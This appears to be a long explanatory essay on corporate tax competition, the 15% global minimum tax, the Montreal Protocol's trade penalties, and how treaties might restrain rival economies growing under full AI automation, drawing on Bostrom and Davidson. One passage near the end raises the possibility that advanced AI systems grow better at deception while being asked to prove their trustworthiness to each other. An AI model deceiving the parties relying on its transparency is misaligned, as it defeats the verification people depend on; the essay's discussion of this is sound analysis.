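When A cuts its rate to 25%, capital moves there until both countries offer the same return after tax, about 7.3%. A collects more despite its lower rate, and B loses nearly a third of its revenue. B does better by matching the cut, but then both collect less than at the start. Each still has a reason to cut again until the rate reaches 18%, where a further cut would attract too little capital to make up for the lower rate. By then both governments have lost 40% of their revenue and neither has gained any capital. The owners of capital have gained what the governments lost, so they have no reason to want an agreement to stop the cuts.

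If the two governments care only about revenue, the race stops at a tax rate of

2(1 − α)/(2 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. That is 9.5% when capital's share is 95%, and 2% when it is 99%. With many competing countries instead of two, the 9.5% falls to 5%.

At today's share of one third, the formula gives a tax rate of 80%, far above what any government charges, so other factors must be pushing rates down. Governments also want the jobs that investment brings, and firms can move profits without moving machines. For instance, an Irish subsidiary can own a patent and charge the rest of the group for using it.

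### Lower rates, higher revenue

Corporate tax rates around the world averaged 40% in 1980 and 24% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank whose sources include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Statutory corporate income tax rates* compares 145 countries and territories, and 114 of them had a lower rate in 2025 than in 2000. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* puts the average at 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2026, so the fall has largely stopped since 2019.

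Revenue moved the other way. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives these averages for its members:

| Share of output | 1965 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax revenue | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| All tax revenue | 24.9% | 30.8% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 33.7% |

Total tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of output in 2024. Public social spending, which covers pensions, health care and benefits, was around 15% of output in 1980. It had risen to 20% by 2019, and the pandemic raised it to 23% in 2020, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Corporate tax revenue also rose in low-income countries, from 0.8% of output in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023.

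Among OECD members, the average corporate tax rate fell from 32.3% in 2000 to 24.1% in 2025. Governments partly made up for this by abolishing deductions and exemptions. Taxable profits also grew, from about 10% of output to 16%, judging by revenue divided by the tax rate. At the 2000 rate, the profits of 2023 would have raised 5.1% of output instead of 3.8%. Competition may therefore have cost governments about 1.3% of output, even though their revenue rose. The true figure is probably smaller, because higher rates would have discouraged some investment and driven some profits abroad.

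### Do governments respond to each other?

Politicians sometimes presented corporate tax cuts as competition with other countries, though rates could also have fallen everywhere because governments independently decided that high ones did harm. When Britain announced a cut from 30% to 28% from April 2008, its finance minister, Gordon Brown, boasted that the new rate would be the lowest among major economies. IFC Review's *Tax competition and the myth of the race to the bottom* quotes his speech but argues that the predicted collapse in capital taxes never came. The magazine covers offshore finance and its readers benefit from tax competition, but the revenue figures support its argument.

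The best-known test is Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano's *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (2008). In their model, a multinational decides how much to invest in each country based on the effective marginal rate, which is the tax on one more investment after all deductions. It decides where to report its profits based on the statutory rate, the percentage written into law. Governments can therefore compete over either rate.

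A study of 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999 estimated that when the average statutory corporate tax rate elsewhere fell by 1 percentage point, a government cut its own by about 0.7 points. Suppose something would lead each government to cut its rate by 1 point if the others left theirs unchanged. Once all of them have responded to each other, each will have cut its rate by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points.

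Devereux and colleagues found that countries responded to each other's tax rates only if they had abolished capital controls, the legal limits on moving money abroad. This suggests that governments were competing, because if they were just following a fashion, countries that kept the controls would have followed it too. The researchers estimate that removing the controls accounts for almost all of the fall in rates.

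Competition can also change who pays. Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2019), in *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, calculated what workers at different incomes owed in tax in OECD countries. Between 1980 and 1993, greater openness to trade and to the movement of capital and people raised taxes most for high earners. Between 1994 and 2007, it raised income tax for the middle class, while the best-paid 1% of workers paid 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points less. The tax burden shifted from one group of workers to another, so this doesn't directly show that workers took over taxes that capital used to pay. But the likely reason for either kind of shift is that governments tax people who can't easily leave.

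### Why large welfare states kept their capital

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that more open economies tend to have bigger governments, among both rich and poor countries, which is the opposite of what we would expect if openness put welfare spending at a disadvantage. His explanation is that trade exposes people to shocks from abroad, and government spending protects them. When he accounted for how volatile a country's trade prices were and how few products it exported, openness was associated with bigger government only when combined with these risks.

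*On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) narrows the claim further, arguing that trade enlarges government where export prices are volatile and the country is democratic. Democracy matters because voters must be able to get the protection they want. *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (Egger, Nigai and Strecker, 2016) mentions a different explanation, that trade makes public spending cheaper.

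These findings concern trade, and a country can trade heavily while keeping its capital at home. They explain why voters wanted welfare states, but not how governments paid for them without driving investors away. Governments did this largely by raising most of their revenue from taxes other than corporate tax. Denmark raised 44% of its output in taxes in 2023, more than any other OECD member, but its corporate tax brought in 3.7% of output, about the OECD average. Personal income tax supplied 57% of Danish revenue. Across the OECD, corporate tax supplies about 12% of tax revenue, while personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages, supply 49%.

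Investors also care about what they earn before tax. Suppose skilled workers, reliable power and honest courts let a factory earn a 12% return in one country, compared with 10% in another. If the first country taxes profits at 25% and the second at 10%, the owner keeps a 9% return in either. Some of what a welfare state spends on people therefore comes back to investors as higher profits.

### What happens when AI does the work

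Under full automation, power grids, ports and data links would still help to attract investment, but schools and hospitals would not. A growth economy can build that infrastructure too, without paying for pensions. Investors would still value courts that enforce contracts and a government that doesn't seize their machines. Welfare spending may help maintain both by preventing unrest, but only while unrest can do serious damage.

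Factories may still cluster around their suppliers, and a government can tax the extra profit they earn from clustering without driving them away. The larger economy probably has this advantage, and in time that would be the growth economy. A welfare economy's surest protection is resources that cannot leave, such as sunny land, minerals and cooling water, because it could tax the income from them heavily without losing them.

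The tax base would shrink just as competition for capital grew fiercer. Taxes on wages would disappear along with wages. Sales taxes on people who live on benefits would mostly return money the government had just paid out. If capital earned 95% of income and natural resources the other 5%, a 15% tax on profits would raise about 14% of output. Taking all the income from resources as well would bring the total to 19%, slightly less than OECD governments spent on social programmes alone in 2019.

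Capital would also leave sooner in a faster-growing economy. An owner can't easily move a factory, but can build the next one elsewhere. If the economy grows at 3% a year, today's factories will still make up about three quarters of the capital stock in ten years, ignoring wear and tear. If it grows at 30%, they will make up only about 7%. At that rate, a country that lost all new investment would be almost irrelevant within a decade, even if every existing machine stayed. Software is even easier to move, since a firm can register an AI model wherever taxes are lowest and use it everywhere else.

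All of this assumes that capital has private owners who are free to move it abroad. If the state owned the machines, it could spend their profits on people without having to attract investors, though it would still grow more slowly than a rival that reinvested everything. Capital controls would also help. Devereux and colleagues' results suggest that these controls kept governments from competing on tax before the 1990s, but a country that stops capital from leaving also has trouble attracting it from abroad.

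### How the 15% minimum works

In 2021, more than 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. The OECD, which coordinated the talks, calls the minimum tax Pillar Two. Large multinationals pay about 44% of corporate tax in the countries that report the figure.

Suppose a group with headquarters in Germany earns €100 million in a country that charges 5%. It pays €5 million there, which leaves a top-up of €10 million. The rules offer it to governments in this order:

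1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company under the income inclusion rule.
3. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to how many of the group's employees and physical assets they have.

The group pays 15% whatever the low-tax country decides. If that country refuses to collect the tax, it attracts no extra investment and loses €10 million to another government. Unlike trade penalties in environmental treaties, the minimum tax works without blocking anyone's goods.

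Many tax havens quickly adopted the minimum tax. Bermuda had promised companies that they would pay no tax on profits until 2035, but it began taxing large multinationals at 15% in 2025. According to the Tax Foundation, six of the 15 countries and territories without a general corporate tax had a 15% top-up tax that year. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave (Speck 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*).

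Ireland, which has charged 12.5% since 2003, also gains. Its government expects the top-up to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). In November 2026 it collected a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes to the top-up and to strong profits at technology firms.

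The minimum tax probably didn't end the long fall in corporate tax rates, because the average rate had levelled off by 2019, two years before the agreement and five before the first countries applied it. It can still prevent another fall. In the two-country example, a 15% minimum makes no difference if capital's share is 90%, because rates stop falling at 18% anyway. If the share is 95%, the minimum raises the final rate from 9.5% to 15%.

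Governments have some ways around the minimum tax. The rules exempt a small return on a group's payroll and physical assets in each country, eventually 5% of their value. If a data centre worth €100 million earns €10 million in a country with no corporate tax, the 15% minimum applies to only half the profit, so the owner pays 7.5% overall. Undercutting other countries' tax rates therefore still attracts machines, which an automated economy would have in great numbers, but it does much less to attract profits that exist only on paper.

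Governments can also compete through refundable tax credits, which are paid to a firm even if it owes no tax. The minimum tax rules count these credits as income rather than as a tax cut. Suppose a firm earns €100 million, pays €16.5 million in tax and gets back a credit of €10 million. Its tax rate under the rules is 16.5/110, or 15%, but it has paid only €6.5 million after the credit. The Tax Foundation reports that governments are considering new credits like these to keep competing for investment.

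### The exemption for American groups

The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies' profits. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so. That June, the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026, the 147 countries and territories that negotiate these rules adopted the exemption as part of a "side-by-side" package. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) gives the official reason: American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Only the United States qualified when the package came out, according to the accounting network RSM.

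American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, the accounting firm EY (2026) explains, so Ireland can keep taxing an American company's Irish profits at 15%. The exemption matters in countries without a domestic top-up tax. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in Germany, taxed at 30%, and $100 million in the Cayman Islands, untaxed. Under the original rules, Germany and other countries could have collected $15 million on the Cayman profits. The American minimum tax combines profits from all foreign countries, so the $30 million paid in Germany can cover both, and the group may owe nothing more.

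A tax haven can therefore again attract the profits of American groups by charging less than 15%. According to the tax news site RegFollower, critics say this exempts powerful multinationals and locks in billions in lost revenue. The European Commission welcomed the package for making the system more stable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package*. Both views can be right, since a dispute with the United States might have ended the minimum tax altogether. The package also includes a later review of whether competition remains fair, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026).

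Other governments could have applied the global minimum tax to American groups without US consent, because those groups have subsidiaries all over the world. They gave up that power when the United States threatened to retaliate. The same rules had worked against Bermuda, which could not retaliate. A growth economy that had outgrown its neighbours could make the same threat as the United States. If its firms had no subsidiaries abroad, other countries would have nothing to tax.

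A growth economy that accepted the minimum tax could no longer lure investors away with a lower rate. It could still grow faster than a welfare economy, because the rules set how much tax firms pay but not how governments spend it. A welfare economy might spend its 15% on pensions while its rival spent the same 15% on building power stations.

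## The Montreal Protocol and what a treaty on growth would need

The global minimum tax leaves each government free to reinvest whatever it collects. A treaty to close a growth gap would have to limit reinvestment or expansion directly, and each party could then get ahead by breaking it. Governments have overcome a similar temptation before. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Any country that kept making CFCs would have saved money and still enjoyed the protection that others paid for.

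Every country eventually signed the Montreal Protocol, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances were gone. In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

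### How the treaty made restraint pay

*Article 4* of the treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could keep trading only if it met the same limits and supplied the data to prove it. As membership grew, the market open to other non-members shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

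Poorer countries needed more persuading. India, which planned to make and use more CFCs, resisted at first. The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol* gives poorer members later deadlines and pays their agreed extra costs out of a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries had until 2020 to give up almost all use of HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs, while poorer ones have until 2030. Contributions to the fund had reached $2.27 billion by 2007. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left unspent from earlier years.

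Chemical companies also stood to gain. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the makers of CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Early members ran little risk of restraining themselves alone, because the treaty took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

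A small example shows why the trade rules and the threshold mattered. Suppose 100 identical countries all trade with each other. Each country that restrains itself loses 3 units a year, but its restraint gives every country, itself included, 0.1 units. If all of them restrain themselves, each gains 10 units and loses 3. But each would be 2.9 units better off if it dropped out, whatever the others did, so without a penalty they all drop out.

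Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and each country loses 0.1 a year for every trading partner it loses. If 20 others have joined, a country that stays out loses 2, while one that joins loses 10.8, made up of 7.9 in trade with the remaining 79 and the 2.9 from before. If 90 others have joined, a country loses 9 by staying out and only 3.8 by joining. Countries prefer to join only when more than 64 others have done so.

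*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes this change as turning the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. A threshold for entry into force helps countries reach the better outcome, in which most join, because no country has to comply until enough have signed.

Refusing to trade also hurts the countries that do it, so outsiders might not have believed the threat. Barrett thinks they believed it because, if members had kept trading, production would have moved to non-members (leakage) and wasted the members' own efforts. As of 2008, members had never had to impose the ban. When Russia threatened to miss its targets, other members hinted at restricting its trade, which was enough to deter it. Barrett argues that a treaty able to stop states from staying out can also stop members from cheating,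 because the most a member can gain by cheating is what it would gain by acting like an outsider, and smaller penalties can deter smaller breaches.

Ozone loss was also an easy problem to solve by treaty. It threatened every country, mainly through skin cancer, and the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were fairly cheap. Restraint therefore put a country at only a slight disadvantage, which a modest threat could outweigh.

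### Climate agreements and the EU's carbon charge

Cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and climate treaties have had weaker penalties. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for world emissions to fall by 20% by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen by 32%. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrialised countries a target of cutting emissions by about 5% on average and set no limits for developing ones. A country that exceeded its target by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next target, so it could escape the penalty by holding out for a generous one. Canada's emissions were 30% above its target in 2005, and its government gave up on meeting it.

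The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts Ronald Reagan, who was pleased to ratify the Montreal Protocol after the Senate approved it unanimously, with a later president who opposed Kyoto as a serious threat to the economy. The Senate had also voted 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto. But according to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, senators from both parties strongly supported the Montreal Protocol's amendment on HFCs, which has a trade penalty. The cost of the cuts probably mattered too, since HFCs are a much smaller part of the economy than fossil fuels.

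The 2015 Paris agreement relies on voluntary pledges. The economist William Nordhaus has instead proposed a climate club whose members would charge an agreed minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds that without a penalty no coalition that makes more than minimal emissions cuts is stable.

His model divides the world into 15 regions and tests tariffs of up to 10%. At carbon prices up to $50 a tonne, a tariff of about 5% or less is enough to get most regions to join. At $100, many stay out even with a 10% tariff. The more a club requires of its members, the heavier the penalty for staying out has to be, and countries are least likely to carry out heavy penalties.

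The EU has come closest to trying something similar. Its carbon border charge, in full force since January 2026, makes importers of goods such as steel and aluminium pay for the carbon released in making them. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be €151 at the first-quarter price of €75.36 per tonne emitted (Carew, 2026, *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*). Importers will pay less until the EU stops giving its own producers free permits.

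*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, and that the EU explicitly recognises Turkey's emissions trading system for this purpose. If the steel plant had already paid €20 a tonne at home, the charge would fall to €111. Other governments therefore have a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the money, much as tax havens have a reason to tax companies themselves under the global minimum tax.

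The charge's first year shows little about whether it works. Importers have not yet paid anything, because they cannot buy the certificates for their 2026 imports until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Accredited verifiers will check emissions reports from foreign plants, but the EU published its guidance for these verifiers only in August. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December to strengthen the charge.

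Barrett doubted in 2008 that such charges could be accurate, because two identical products from the same country may have very different emissions. Even an accurate charge would only remove the advantage that foreign producers have in the European market. It would not punish a country for the emissions from what it makes and uses at home.

### What a treaty on growth would have to measure

Suppose two automated economies could each grow at 30% a year, but welfare in each would be highest at 14.5% growth (with ρ = 1% and θ = 2). If each reinvests everything because it fears the other, both end up worse off than under a treaty that held them to 14.5%. But either could grow 15.5 percentage points a year faster by secretly breaking the treaty.

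Inspectors would need to see how much capital each side had. Investment accounts are easy to falsify, since a government can record a robot factory as a hospital. Power stations, mines and data centres are harder to hide, and so is the heat they give off. If energy use kept pace with output, then after two years a party that claimed to grow at 14.5% but grew at 30% would be using 36% more energy than its accounts implied.

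A limit on total capital would be easier to enforce than a limit on yearly growth. Suppose inspectors can estimate capital to within 10%. A party growing 15.5 percentage points a year too fast would exceed that margin after about seven months, and one growing 1 point too fast would take more than nine years, but either would be only about 10% ahead when the excess became detectable. Larger leads would build up if inspectors could not see some of the capital, or if the parties spent years arguing over the evidence.

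| Time before detection | Lead of a party that gains 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% |
| 1 year | 17% |
| 2 years | 36% |
| 5 years | 117% |

The Montreal Protocol's procedures would be much too slow for a treaty on growth. Members report their own production and trade, so the evidence of a breach would come from the economy that was cheating. They have nine months after the end of each year to report, so the figures for a breach that began in January might arrive 21 months later, when the cheating economy would be 31% ahead.

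Independent checks on ozone-depleting gases have sometimes taken longer still. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise around 2012, but scientists did not report the increase until 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China the following year. Members at the November 2026 meeting that set the fund's budget also discussed an unexplained gap between reported emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 and the amount in the atmosphere. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. Most of these gases end up in air that anyone can sample, but an underground factory might leave no such trace outside the country that built it.

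A treaty on growth would need inspectors who could enter sites without waiting for permission, and sensors that no single party controlled. It would also need a penalty large enough to erase a cheat's lead. If a party cheats for two years and then stops, it stays 36% ahead whether both sides return to the treaty rate or both abandon the treaty and reinvest everything. To restore equality, it would have to hand over 13% of its capital to the other side. If a trade penalty instead held its growth 5 points below the other party's, erasing the lead would take about six years. Deterring cheats would take a larger penalty, because if they only lose their lead when caught, they still stand to gain from cheating whenever inspectors might miss it.

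Substitutes for capital would be hard to find. Companies could replace CFCs with gases that did the same job, but a government that wants to be larger than its neighbour has no replacement for capital. If it only wants to be safe, better defences might be enough.

### Hidden strength and broken promises

Even rational parties may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain two obstacles, one of which is private information. States need to know each other's strength to strike a bargain, but a state that proves its strength may weaken itself. The United States, for example, might be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Inspections under a growth treaty would carry the same danger, because a complete list of a country's data centres would show an enemy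 where to attack.

Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a government might prove that its recorded capital was below the limit without disclosing where any of it was. The proof would not rule out a factory missing from the records or show how determined a leader was to fight. Reliable lie detectors could reveal a leader's determination if they were invented, and so might AI negotiators whose intentions the other side could examine.

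The other obstacle is that states cannot make binding commitments, since no court can hold a state to its word once it has grown stronger. Assadi reviews a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should first place large sums in escrow with a third party, which would withhold the money from any country that cheats.

The deposit in a growth treaty would have to be very large. After two years of cheating, restoring equality would take a payment worth 18% of the honest party's capital. If the economies grew at 14.5% a year, a deposit of fixed value would also halve relative to them every five years, so both sides would have to keep adding to it. The holder would have to be someone neither side could rob or intimidate. Escrow run by software already exists, though mainly criminals use it, often for ransom payments. Assadi thinks it might eventually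 become robust enough for treaties.

Rivals might also jointly build machines that enforced their agreement automatically. They would first have to trust each other's engineering, and the prize-winning inspection program that secretly passed fake warheads shows how hard that is. Assadi notes that the trick might have failed if the program had been written in a language that allowed a mathematical proof of what it did. Even then, one side might misunderstand what it had agreed to build.

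Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve both problems by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi is not convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or change than human brains are for people. AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them. But they could also become better at deception, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that gains in transparency will outweigh gains in deception.

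Greater wealth could make agreement easier. Assadi cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel that as people get richer, there is more to steal but they have less use for what they could take, and that the second effect is stronger. Under the θ = 2 welfare formula, a rich person is already close to the greatest possible welfare, so cheating could add almost nothing to it. But this depends on how quickly people's wants run out, and an AI system in charge of an economy might never run out of wants.

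### Rivals that a treaty cannot hold

How much trade penalties can hurt a country depends on how much it trades. If a country sells 20% of its output abroad, a 5% tariff costs it at most about 1% of output. In an economy that reinvests all its net output at a 30% return, losing 1% of that output lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points, while breaking the treaty raises growth by 15.5 points. Even a complete trade ban that cost 10% of net output would lower growth by only 3 points.

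Other countries could do more damage by withholding something the growth economy cannot produce, such as advanced chips or a rare mineral. This would work only until that economy can produce the thing itself or do without it, and full automation would shorten that time. Once the growth economy is self-sufficient, only states with enough combined power to compel it could enforce the treaty.

If whoever runs the growth economy wants growth for its own sake, a treaty to slow down takes away the one thing they value. Carlsmith compares dealing with such a rival to playing against a program that always cheats, even if you cooperate first. He adds that such a rival might also enjoy building weapons, in which case it would lose nothing it cared about in an arms race.

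Such a rival might still accept a treaty that divided resources and let each side grow as fast as it liked within its own share. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. It can expect to get 48% of them by fighting, so it does better under a treaty that gives it half. But if it then outgrows the other side until its chance of winning reaches 80%, it can expect to get 64% by fighting and has no reason to keep to the treaty.

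## A coalition large enough to set the rules

A rival that wants growth for its own sake will keep a treaty only while someone can force it to. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people who care about more than growth can be safe only under a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top. A singleton may not be necessary, though. If larger economies grow faster, a coalition with somewhat more than half of world output could spend on its people and still outgrow everyone else.

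### Why Bostrom thinks only one authority would work

Bostrom contrasts eudaemonic agents, who spend time and resources on things like love, art and games for their own sake, with agents that put everything into multiplying. His main example is uploads, human minds copied into software. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that kept doing these things themselves would enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads would outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend their lives on drudgery.

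The eudaemonic agents might die out or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the multipliers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. People who cared only about welfare within their own economy might not see it as a disaster.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent multipliers from arising, since some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could, and minds change as they learn. The alternative is to change what competition rewards. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would be simple but costly, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic ways of life. He argues that a free market wouldn't protect these ways of life. Powerful multipliers might rob the people who live them or buy favourable laws, later generations might not share those people's values,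 and everyone who wanted these ways of life to survive would prefer somebody else to pay.

Suppose growth-minded firms and welfare-minded firms each own half of a country's capital, and grow at 30% and 27% a year. A yearly tax of 1.5% on the first group's capital, paid to the second, brings both to 28.5%, so neither gains on the other. But this moves the competition from firms to countries. The whole country now grows at 28.5%, so its size relative to a foreign rival that grows at 30% halves every 46 years. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might cut its welfare spending long before any rival overtook it.

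A singleton escapes the problem if it has no outside competitors and no internal group can overturn its constitution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom suggests in *What is a Singleton?* that one could even form without conquest if all advanced cultures came to share the same values. A singleton wouldn't have to eliminate growth-minded agents, some of which might produce wealth that benefits everyone. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out his bleak scenarios, not that they are likely.

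His claim that a merely local power must eventually lose depends on the unstated assumption that whoever reinvests a larger share grows faster. This is true under constant returns, where an economy's size doesn't affect its growth rate.

### Growth that speeds up with size

The researcher Tom Davidson explores the opposite case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. In recent history, he observes, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and at equal growth rates their relative sizes stay the same. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can, might change this. An economy could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output and improve technology, so growth would keep accelerating. Davidson describes this with the formula

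Y(t) = Y0/(1 − *k*Y0*t*)

where Y0 is a bloc's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* measures how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so a bloc that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite after 1/(*k*Y0) years. No real economy could get there, but the date indicates how soon growth would become extreme.

Suppose two blocs produce 60% and 40% of world output and initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc's formal limit is 16.7 years away.

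| | Start | Nine tenths of the time to the limit (15 years) | 99 hundredths (16.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bloc's yearly growth rate | 6% | 60% | 600% |
| Larger bloc's output, compared with its start | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Smaller bloc's output, compared with its start | 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Larger bloc's share of world output | 60% | 86% | 98% |

The smaller bloc nearly triples its output but still becomes economically irrelevant. Most of the change comes in the last few years, so a long period of modest divergence would give little warning.

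At 600% a year, output doubles every six weeks. Davidson finds doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His formula leaves out trade and shared technology, which are part of the reason small countries today don't generally grow more slowly than large ones.

### How much the coalition can spend on its people

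Davidson doesn't consider a bloc that spends on welfare, but his formula needs only one extra term to include it. Suppose a coalition with a share *s* of world output diverts a fraction *c* of its investment to people's lives, while the rest of the world reinvests everything. The coalition's growth rate is then proportional to (1 − *c*)*s* and its rival's to 1 − *s*. The coalition pulls ahead if

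(1 − *c*)*s* > 1 − *s*

| Coalition's share of world output | Investment it can divert and still keep pace |
|---|---|
| 51% | 4% |
| 55% | 18% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% |

If a coalition with 60% of world output diverts exactly a third, it grows at the same rate as its rival and their shares stay constant. Diverting slightly more or less starts a self-reinforcing change in shares. If the coalition diverts 30%, its share rises to 68% by the time it has grown tenfold and 90% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. If it diverts 40%, the rival grows faster, and the coalition's share falls to 44% by the time the rival has grown tenfold and 12% by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold.

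Moderate spending slows a large coalition only slightly. A 60% coalition that diverts a tenth of its investment from the start takes 16.7 years to grow tenfold instead of 15, and ends up with 83% of world output instead of 86%. The share it can divert also rises as it pulls ahead. With 83% of world output, it could divert up to 80% of its investment and still keep pace. Under constant returns, however, the same spending makes an economy of any size fall behind.

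The coalition would need a much larger majority to maintain present living standards. Household consumption is currently 58% of world output. If the coalition went on consuming that share of what it could invest, it would need 70% of the total to outgrow a rival that consumed nothing. A real rival would probably consume something. If it consumed 38%, as China does, the coalition would need about 60%.

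Under the same condition, a growth economy that started with 60% of world output would leave the others almost no way to save themselves by cutting spending on people. By the time it had grown tenfold, their share would fall from 40% to 13% if they diverted a tenth of their investment to people, and to 14% if they diverted none. A growth economy might not need a majority, since 30% of world output would be enough if everyone else went on consuming 58% of theirs.

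Davidson thinks even a single company could outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. Suppose a company held a monopoly on the best AI, acquired $1 trillion of machinery and doubled that stock every month. After nine months it would own $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world now. At one doubling a year, the company would need nearly nine years to pass that total, and its government would have ample time to step in.

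### Trade, secrets and later splits

Davidson considers four objections to his argument. One is that the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so all the other countries would be the larger economy if they traded freely with each other. By the time they had grown tenfold, the American share would be under 5%. A bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. A gain like Britain's in the industrial revolution, which he puts at eightfold, would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

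But no country makes everything it needs. Computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The larger bloc would still be larger. It could threaten to cut off trade unless it got terms that preserved its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

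This reply works only if both sides suffer about equally. If a 60% coalition lost a third of its output and its rival lost nothing, the two would be the same size. Losses from ending trade also reduce what the coalition can spare for welfare. If it lost a fifth of its output and its rival lost nothing, it could divert only a sixth of its investment to its people, half the share it could have diverted before.

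Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy what leaders invent. Japan and China caught up quickly by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. If technology spreads freely, each bloc's growth depends on the world's total output and on how much that bloc reinvests. The coalition's size then gives it no advantage, and it falls behind again if it keeps spending any share of its output on people.

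To stay ahead, the coalition would have to stop its own firms from selling their best products abroad. Davidson expects this to be very difficult. German factories could build robots with guidance from American AI. Both sides would make large profits, and the robots would stay in Germany. American firms would compete for such deals, and many Americans would object to making friendly democracies poorer by blocking them. Limits on exports would also conflict with current US policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Trump White House presents technology exports as a way to achieve American dominance.

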